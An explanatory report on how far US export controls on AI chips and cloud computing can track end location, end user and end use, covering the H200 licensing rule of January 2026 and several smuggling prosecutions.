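# How Far Controls on the Sale of AI Chips and Cloud Computing Can Track Their End Use

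## What is sold, who sells it and what "end use" means

Export controls on AI chips are government rules about who abroad may receive the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. The United States has the most extensive set and aims it mainly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers and enforces controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Today's chip controls go back to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted exports of certain advanced chips and computers containing them, and separately restricted goods intended for supercomputers in China.

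These controls work mainly by checking the buyer before the seller delivers the goods. The harm they aim to prevent comes later, when somebody uses the chip, and by then the seller can usually no longer track it.

### The hardware

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images in video games. The H100, a GPU that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, has become the usual standard for comparison. A server is a computer that does work for other machines over a network, and an AI server typically holds eight AI chips alongside ordinary processors and memory. A data center is a building full of servers, with the power supply, cooling and fast cabling that let thousands of chips work on one job.

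AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add a third. A chatbot is essentially a very long list of numbers, and producing each word of an answer takes billions of these operations. Training repeats them over an enormous body of text, adjusting the list a little each time. An engineer simulating the air around a missile uses the same operations, dividing the air into small cells and computing, moment by moment, how the pressure and temperature in each cell affect its neighbors. These simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, while an H100 is far faster on the 8-bit and 16-bit numbers that suffice for most AI work. But it can do both, and nothing in its hardware distinguishes civilian from military calculations.

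That overlap is the stated reason for the controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the 2022 rule and answered public comments on it, lists Chinese military planning, logistics, radar and signals intelligence among the uses of advanced computers, along with the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also says that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian and military bodies share technology, had made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civilian ends. One commenter objected that Chinese military systems mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS agreed that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but said that the most advanced weapons do. BIS was defending its own rule, but civilian purchases are hard to tell from military ones whether or not it is right about which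 chips weapons need.

Since US rules cannot sort chips by purpose, they sort them by speed. The measure is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add computations per second, in trillions. The 2 reflects an industry habit of counting one multiply-and-add as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS may simply be the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already contains the factor of 2, so the remaining step is to multiply by 8, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs at roughly half the speed and the answer comes out the same.

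A chip designed or marketed for data centers falls under the strictest entry on the US control list if its TPP is at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 can also fall under that entry if its performance is high enough relative to its chip area. The entry covers many designs besides GPUs, including Google's tensor processing units and other chips built for a single kind of task. BIS adopted the formula in 2023 after exporters complained that the previous one relied on the word "operations", which the rule had not defined. The new formula made classification more objective, but it cannot distinguish chips by purpose, because an H100 has the same TPP whether it goes to a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

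### From designer to tenant

Nvidia designs the H100 and pays a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, TSMC, to make it. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some end customers buy chips directly from the designer, some buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others buy through distributors and resellers. The loss of information about the buyer is easiest to see on the longest sales route.

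Nvidia sells the chip to a server builder. It knows this customer well, because there are few such companies and it deals with them constantly, but it need not know who the finished server is for. The server builder sells to a distributor, which is also a large and familiar company. Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as the main distributors. Distributors rarely sell to end customers. They supply resellers, which are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world. A distributor knows the reseller's name and credit, plus whatever the reseller chooses to pass on about its own customer.

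The reseller is the first party on this route to deal with whoever will operate the server. It may have little more than a delivery address and a statement of intended use. If the buyer is a data center operator that rents out its machines, the operator knows the tenant's account details, how many chips the tenant has rented and for how long. Only the tenant knows for certain what the chips are computing, and the companies with large compliance departments are at the opposite end of the chain.

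Each handover is therefore a point of sale, and US law can apply to any of them, whether it is the original export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer inside a foreign country. Nvidia's check on a server builder and a reseller's check on a start-up that wants forty servers both happen at the point of sale, but they reveal quite different things. The cloud tenant does not buy a chip, and as of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, according to Avellar and Grunewald. A rule in effect since November 19, 2026 addresses that access indirectly, by requiring a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

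Avellar and Grunewald think an auditor could not recover the lost information for every chip by following the paperwork, because the trail crosses too many countries and intermediaries and people can forge documents. They expect such checks to confirm only that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling directly to barred customers or for barred uses.

### Location, user and use

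People often say that a government wants to know "where the chips went", a phrase that combines three separate facts: where a chip is (its end location), who controls or rents it (its end user), and what it is used to do (its end use). A regulator may know one of these perfectly and be wrong about the others.

A data center in Malaysia might lawfully buy servers and rent a hundred of them to an animation studio. When the studio's contract ends, the operator might rent the same servers to a new company without knowing that it belongs to a Chinese arms supplier on the Entity List, the US list of organizations that may not receive specified goods without a license. An inspector checking serial numbers would still find every chip in its rack at the location given in the paperwork, even though the rules bar the new end user.

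An engineering institute might instead occupy that building, with the same servers on a long lease. For two years its staff model wind loads on bridges. Then they accept a contract to model the airflow over a hypersonic warhead. The location, user and rent payments stay the same, and a fresh check of the institute's identity and ownership would reveal nothing new. Only the end use has changed, and all the staff had to do was load different software.

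Renting also makes the legal term "end-user" harder to apply. BIS defines an end-user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, which suits a machine tool that its owner installs and operates. In a rented data center, the operator receives the chip and the tenant uses it. License rules have begun to distinguish between the two. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) requires anyone applying to sell certain chips to China to also list remote users with ties to China and several other countries.

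Of the three facts, a chip's location appears the easiest to establish, followed by its user and then its use. Avellar and Grunewald rated ten verification methods by how reliably each would expose a violation, and all three rated "high" concern location. Both methods for checking users were rated "medium", while of the two for checking use, one was rated "medium" and the other "low". These ratings are judgments, not test results, and cover only methods that could be in place within about a year. Still, the ordering is what one would expect, because a chip must be in some physical place, while a company can hide its owners and a program can be replaced in minutes.

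### Licenses and the reach of US law

An export license is BIS's permission for a particular export, re-export or other regulated activity, often with conditions on what the recipient may do. Some goods need no license for some destinations, and others are covered by a license exception, a standing permission for any exporter who meets its terms. When BIS does require a license, the seller applies, names the parties and the intended use, and waits while BIS and other agencies review the application. BIS can impose civil penalties on violators itself, while the Department of Justice handles criminal charges.

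BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives the legal basis for US control over a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Singapore. The regulations cover everything inside the United States, goods of US origin wherever they are, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. They also cover certain foreign-made "direct products" of American technology. Under the advanced computing version of this last rule, a foreign-made chip that meets the control list's performance limits is subject to US law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. Such a chip is also covered if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is itself such a product. Nearly all makers of leading-edge chips use American equipment or design software, so the rule covers nearly all of them.

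The rule covers chips going anywhere in the world, but BIS does not enforce all of it. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce certain new requirements from a rule issued that January. A year later BIS (2026) clarified that the pause does not help buyers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a license even though Singapore is not on the list. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a law firm's note on the guidance, traces this requirement to November 2023. Because the requirement depends on who owns the buyer, a seller cannot comply just by checking the shipping address.

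Foreign resellers are liable under US law just as American ones are, but the law is harder to enforce against them. To try one in an American court, the Department of Justice usually needs an arrest abroad and an extradition. It may also need help from a foreign company's government to see the company's sales records.

### What a seller has to know

Much of the law on end use depends on the seller's state of mind. Avellar and Grunewald explain that after a resale, Nvidia or a server builder is responsible for what happens to the chips only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert them, that is, to send them to an unauthorized place, user or use. BIS defines knowledge to include certainty, near-certainty and "awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. Investigators may infer such awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or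 willfully avoids finding out the facts.

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance explains how this works for sellers. The seller first looks for red flags, which are abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper destination, user or use. If there are none, the seller may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. If there is a red flag, the seller must inquire, and the sale may go ahead if the answers explain it. Otherwise, the seller must either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. A seller who proceeds anyway risks a finding of knowledge.

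Some of the listed flags describe obvious mismatches, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Others fit the chip trade closely, such as a customer with little business background, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, or a buyer who declines routine installation. One flag, which specifically mentions advanced computing items, concerns orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, for instance because the buyer is a distributor that would never use the equipment itself. Many AI chips pass through distributors, so this flag could arise very often.

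The guidance also forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to steer customers away from talking about end use, and BIS can attribute what one employee knows to the whole firm. Even so, the duty begins with information that happens to reach the seller. A buyer with a plausible line of business, a clean ownership record and a well-drafted end-use statement may raise no flags, in which case a seller who checks nothing further has usually complied with the law.

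BIS has recently enforced the knowledge standard more aggressively. In July 2025 a company that sells chip-design software pleaded guilty and reached a parallel settlement with BIS, agreeing to pay $140 million over exports to China. According to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), the BIS settlement was based on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, and not just on what it actually knew. This makes it riskier for exporters to ignore warning signs. But a settlement does not establish how high the probability has to be, so exporters still have to guess when an order is ambiguous.

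### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about the end use of AI chips comes from several kinds of sources. Legal texts show what sellers must ask, but not how carefully they ask it. Prosecutions provide names, dates and shipping routes, but only for schemes that investigators discovered, and an indictment is only an accusation. Trade records and estimates cover quantities and rarely identify a user. An inspection covers one building on one day. Engineers have tested ways to locate chips and to recognize their workload, the computation a set of chips is running, but under conditions the engineers chose themselves. Some of the more ambitious schemes for proving what a chip has computed exist mainly as theory. Other dual-use goods have been controlled for longer, but goods such as centrifuges can't be rented over the internet as chips can.

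These kinds of evidence don't support a single verdict because they concern different facts. A court record of a thousand smuggled chips shows that location checks failed, but not what the chips were later used to compute. A signal test that placed every chip in the right city would not identify any of the customers renting computing time on them.

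## What export rules ask a chip seller to find out

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, control AI chips in two ways. Part 742 bases license requirements on the item and its destination, so a seller needs to know the chip's specifications, the country it is going to and, for the most advanced chips, the country where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Part 744 can require a license even where part 742 does not, based on who will use the chip and for what. The seller therefore also needs to know whether the chip will end up with a weapons program, a military body or a company on the Entity List.

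A seller can collect the facts for part 742 before shipping the goods. Part 744 depends on what somebody will do with them afterwards, which can be hard for the seller to establish. For example, Nvidia developed the H20, a slower version of the H100, to stay under the limits that BIS set for China in 2023. In April 2025 the US government required a license for it anyway, citing the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). BIS defines a supercomputer by the total computing speed within a given volume of space, so whether the chips become part of one depends on how many the buyer installs together.

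The government let H20 sales resume that July. John Moolenaar, who heads a House of Representatives committee on China, then wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the Chinese internet company Tencent, which had reportedly trained a model on H20s. The training had probably needed enough computing power to meet the supercomputer definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. This was an estimate based on what the training required rather than a count of chips in a building, and the H20's datasheet could not have shown whether the definition was met.

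The limits on the chips themselves have changed several times. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China, such as the H800, with slower links. In 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and began requiring licenses for buyers outside arms-embargoed countries if their ultimate parent was headquartered in one. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended license requirements to nearly the whole world, with exemptions for close allies and caps on how much computing power most other countries could import. BIS paused enforcement of this rule that May.

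### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory, to approved customers in China. BIS changed its licensing policy to match on January 15, 2026. It had previously reviewed applications to export such chips under a presumption of denial, so applicants could expect a refusal. It now reviews them case by case for exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau, if the applicant submits nine certifications. BIS can still refuse an applicant who submits all nine (Federal Register, 2026).

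The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100's, and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, is just below them. The TPP limit is more than four times the TPP of 4,800 at which the strictest entry on the control list begins, so the rules allow very capable chips and exclude mainly the newer generations.

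The manufacturer supplies these figures, and an independent laboratory confirms them. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It must review every shipment, but it may test a representative sample that it picks itself. Chips assembled in Taiwan therefore pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25 percent tariff on them. The laboratory test is the only condition that requires an independent measurement. Because it measures only the chip, an H200 bound for a weapons designer would pass as easily as one bound for a video-streaming company.

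BIS relies on the seller's own books to check the volume cap. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States since that product went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000. BIS can audit these figures in California and compare them with export declarations without tracking the chips abroad. The domestic figure is less reliable than it looks, because a sale counts only if the customer will use the chip in the United States, and an American buyer can also resell it. The seller must also certify that exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. BIS can look for late orders, but it would partly have to guess what a factory would otherwise have made.

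The other conditions concern the buyer, and to meet them the seller mostly passes on what the buyer says. The applicant confirms that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also confirms that no such user, and no company on the Entity List, will get remote access. Checking a name against the Entity List takes minutes, but finding out whether a listed company is acting through an unlisted one takes much longer, and no one can yet check a promise about future use.

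The ultimate consignee, which finally receives the chips, has to describe its know-your-customer procedures for keeping out barred remote users. The seller forwards this description to BIS, along with one of the consignee's physical security. An inspector could later confirm that the building has guards and locks, but someone would have to go through the consignee's customer files, which are in China, to find out whether its staff follow the procedures.

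The applicant must also list any intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parents have their headquarters there. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm's note on the rule, interprets this as including the users' addresses and ownership. The seller again gets the list from the consignee. Read literally, the rule would require the list for a Chinese cloud company to include nearly every tenant due to use the chips, because the company's customers are largely Chinese. But the list covers only the tenants the operator expects when the seller applies, and tenants change. If BIS could see the operator's billing records, it could find out who actually rented the chips.

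If the consignee rents out computing power, the seller must also verify that the consignee will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a copy fits on an ordinary disk drive. Several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which would seem to break this condition. That breach is the easiest to notice because the model is public, but the seller would see no trace of a private copy handed to an arms company.

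BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant certifications by methods it considers appropriate but does not specify. The rule sets no date by which the buyer must report again, although individual licenses can add conditions. Mayer Brown noted that BIS was about to receive at least $10 million to enforce the restrictions on users and uses for chips of this class. That might pay for more checks, but they would still depend on access to Chinese data centers.

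### Chinese companies outside China

The case-by-case policy applies only to end users located in China and Macau. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia wants H200s, BIS still presumes that it will deny the license. A Chinese internet company therefore has a better chance of getting a license for its data center in Beijing than for one it owns in Malaysia. In the rule, BIS gives no reason for this difference.

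The BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 made clear that sellers still needed a license to send advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in Singapore. The pause in enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule did not change this, because the license requirement never depended on that rule.

The seller has to trace the buyer's ownership up to its ultimate parent company. The buyer declares its parent, and the seller can compare the declaration with company registers and commercial databases. Anyone can repeat that comparison after delivery, which makes ownership easier to check than how the chips are used. But some registers don't show who a nominee shareholder represents, and a company can change owners soon after its servers arrive. An ownership check also misses a Singaporean-owned operator that rents its machines to a Chinese customer, a gap that BIS left to the remote access rule of November 2026.

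### What the licensing records contain

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of applications to sell AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. License applications are normally confidential, so the records gave a rare view of how BIS applies its own conditions. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved 879,868, about 26 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Some of the remaining applications may still have been pending rather than refused.

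Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion "low" in every application, according to a committee statement quoted in *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), an article by RedState, a conservative news site that reviewed the records. An answer that never varies cannot help an official decide which applications to examine more closely, though the applicants may have believed it each time.

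The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are now on a Pentagon list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, calling it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips were for such companies. RedState found that Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but that the other three joined it in June 2026, after the period the records cover. So only about 17 percent of the chips were for a company that was listed at the time of approval. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List, and BIS cannot tell from it what a company will run on a particular server.

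The New York Times visited the listed address of New Matrix, a Beijing company that BIS had cleared to handle H200s, and found an empty space with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the firm and the property managers had no record of it, according to the Times report, reprinted in The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to an investment firm that the US put on the Entity List in 2024. Times reporters had also found a deserted office at the address of another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts believed was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List.

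BIS had approved New Matrix to assemble the chips into servers for another company, though some retellings suggest it was the buyer. Maginfra apparently had the same role as New Matrix. The January rule requires KYC procedures and a description of physical security only from the ultimate consignee, so a company can handle every chip on the way there without providing either. New Matrix's empty office does not prove diversion, since a firm may work from another address, and New Matrix listed this one only in the fall, after BIS had approved it. When BIS approved it, its registered address was a compound on the outskirts of Beijing that thousands of other firms also use on paper. BIS may still have had grounds for questions, since the Times found little information about New Matrix online. As RedState notes, the red flags for chip sales that BIS published in May 2025 include a company with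 little or no online presence.

RedState also found an application, dated April 6, 2026, to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service in Hong Kong. According to research by the Times and the data company Strider Technologies, the group that owns Lettall also owns 80 percent of a maker of components for Chinese missiles and radar. Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to Lettall and will not do so. The application described the risk of diversion as low, although, if the research is right, an outsider could have found the link in ownership records.

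### How many chips arrived

A company that gets a license may never make the sale. When the same House committee released licensing data on two other blacklisted Chinese companies in 2021, the Commerce Department replied that companies use only about half of all licenses, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. The share was much lower at first for the H200, partly because China did not want many of the chips and restricted imports to promote processors made at home.

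In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The records released in November, which stop in May, mark the approved orders as "not shipped". On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters.

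The autumn figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed products to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, then said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that the sum covers the whole Hopper family of chips, which includes the H200. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, in a report carried by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. One source said that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

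If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, which is far too little. At $30,000 a chip, a round figure for illustration, the money would buy 80,000. Sales in the previous quarter were smaller, so they cannot easily account for the rest. Nvidia may have shipped chips before recording the revenue, the stock may include chips from other sellers, or the sources may be wrong about its size.

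BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so a shipment to a Hong Kong warehouse counts as an export to China under US law even if the chips have not cleared mainland customs. These reports suggest that tens of thousands of H200s entered the mainland with both governments' approval, but the evidence comes largely from one unnamed source, and there is no public count.

### Selling with conditions, or refusing

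The Trump administration and Nvidia defend licensed sales on grounds of competition. Kessler said in January that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Financial Express. The administration also argues that the chips are generations behind the best, as Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long maintained that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans push Chinese suppliers to improve, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. BIS adds in the January rule that the conditions will increase transparency. This claim has some merit, because a license applicant must give BIS a name, a site and a list of tenants, none of which BIS gets from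 someone who buys from a smuggler.

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would "supercharge" the country's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). At the same hearing, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that private Chinese companies buy chips for work that ultimately helps the military. If he is right, a certificate of civilian use gives little assurance even when the signer is honest, because the company can take on military work later. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubts that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia does enough to ensure that buyers follow the license terms. BIS avoids this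 problem when it refuses a license, because it needs to know only the chip's specifications and the buyer's location and ownership.

The Commerce Department replies that the January rule added significant national security requirements, and Nvidia says that its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Neither reply addresses the objection, which is about use, because the requirements that BIS can enforce from Washington concern the chip and the quantity.

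A better reply is that refusing a license also leaves a verification problem. A refused buyer can still look for smuggled chips or rent them abroad, and BIS then has no application on file to check against. The opponents seem to accept this, because they want more than refusal. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS issues a license for advanced chips to China, and he also supports the Chip Security Act, a bill to strengthen safeguards on the chips that American companies export.

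In his 2025 letter about the H20, Moolenaar questioned the comparison behind the administration's argument about dependence. He thought officials should compare a chip with the best that China can make in volume, not the best American one, and allow sales only of chips slightly above that level. China's import restrictions also weaken Huang's argument, since sales can create dependence only if the Chinese government lets companies buy. The restrictions have also left the dispute over conditions largely untested, because so few H200s have been delivered that hardly any Chinese operator has yet been in a position to follow or violate its list of tenants.

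Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* quotes him as placing the smuggling with "our customer's customer's customer". KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Mast had accused him of "willful blindness" two days earlier. The phrase echoes the knowledge standard, but Mast was making a political accusation, not a finding. For direct sales to China, the January rule makes it harder to plead such ignorance, because the applicant must name the final recipient and its intended tenants. Until the remote access rule added license requirements in Singapore in November, a server builder selling to an unlisted, non-Chinese distributor there had no comparable duty and could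 take the distributor's word if it saw no red flags.

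## What prosecutions show about how chips are diverted

Court cases have identified the distant customers whom Jensen Huang blamed for smuggling, but the accused in the largest case include a director of a company that buys directly from Nvidia. By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, according to an official statement quoted in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Two of the men described below have pleaded guilty, and most of the other allegations have not yet gone to trial.

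### Super Micro and the buyer in Bangkok

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people associated with Super Micro, an American server builder. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, senior vice president and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to the buyer through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

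The buyer placed about $2.5 billion in orders in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department has quantified the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers went to China, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. The servers contained H100s, H200s and the newer B200s. The sales needed no license at the time, so Super Micro was responsible for checking the buyer.

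Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. They also allege that Chang helped control what the auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data center space for its servers.

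The group allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas for an audit in August 2025, then used some of them again when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect that December. Sun and another broker had put serial number labels on these before the inspection, so an officer who only compared numbers with a list might have found nothing missing. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it worked. Both visits took place months after the spring shipments had left.

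Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea does not establish what Liaw and Chang did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). A judge postponed Liaw's trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

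Super Micro pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant. Its chief executive has since said that the accused deceived the company too. That may be true of the compliance staff, but BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole firm, and Liaw sat on the board. Fortune (2026) reported that the independent directors' investigation covered the transactions in the indictment and "a selection of other customers who bought restricted products".

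### Whether the buyer could have run the servers

Bloomberg identified the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data center space needed to run what it was buying. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in operation, so a project of that size should have attracted attention.

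A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In another smuggling case, against the Californian dealer Greg Lui, a server with H100 chips cost about $280,000. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so together they would draw up to nearly 90 megawatts, not counting cooling. Some of OBON's servers held newer chips, which cost more but also use more power, so the total would not change very much.

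Nvidia rejected the argument. A spokesperson called a startup's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and said that startups can use servers as collateral to raise money and secure data center space. The defense has some merit, since companies do order servers before their buildings are ready. But AI servers lose value quickly, so growth alone doesn't adequately explain why a company would keep buying them for many months with nowhere to plug them in. BIS seems to agree, as its red flags for chip sales, which date from about when the heaviest shipments ended, include a data center that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.

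Super Micro, which took the orders, was better placed than Nvidia to ask whether the buyer had a building and power for the servers. The alleged false leases suggest that somebody did ask, and that the buyer expected a document to be enough. A call to the landlord or the electricity company might have exposed the leases as false. Such a check can't stop a buyer with a real building and power contract from reselling its servers, but it would have been a serious obstacle for a company that had neither.

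### American buyers and false paperwork

Other smugglers bought their chips inside the United States. The Texan businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says the scheme involved "at least $160 million" worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. That sum includes chips that agents kept from going overseas, which the US Attorney valued at about $100 million, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The local news site Covering Katy reports an estimate that about $50 million worth reached China.

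Hsu bought the chips through his company, Hao Global, from a supplier in North Carolina. A sale between American companies is not an export, so it needs no license, though the knowledge standard still applied to the supplier. The supplier might have discovered that Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets. Hao Global also received more than $50 million by wire from China, but a bank could see that more easily than a seller could. Hsu then exported the chips himself and falsified the shipping papers. The court set his sentencing for February 2026.

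Prosecutors charged two more men in the same investigation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. In Gong's case, they allege that middlemen told sellers the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license, that workers in US warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and that the export forms described the goods as ordinary computer parts. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly helped organize inspections of the relabeled goods and discussed what to tell the authorities who had detained a shipment. The Wire China reports that both men have pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors announced the case on the day the government said it would allow H200 sales to China.

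Lui's case is larger but follows a similar route. He owned Earthmade Computer, a dealer near Los Angeles, and FBI agents arrested him on October 1, 2026. The charges are conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors say that Lui bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, named acceptable users in Malaysia and Singapore, and had the servers sent on to China (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026).

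In one order, Lui bought 27 H100 servers from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an associate allegedly told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). If so, the packing list was accurate but showed only the first stop, and the manufacturer's only information about who would use the servers came from Lui's documents.

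Earthmade received more than $176 million in ten months of 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. A shipping company has little use for an AI server, and compliance officers look for payments from parties that will not use the goods. But this money went to Lui, the man accused of running the scheme, and the manufacturer would have seen only the payments it received from Earthmade.

### Salespeople as inspectors

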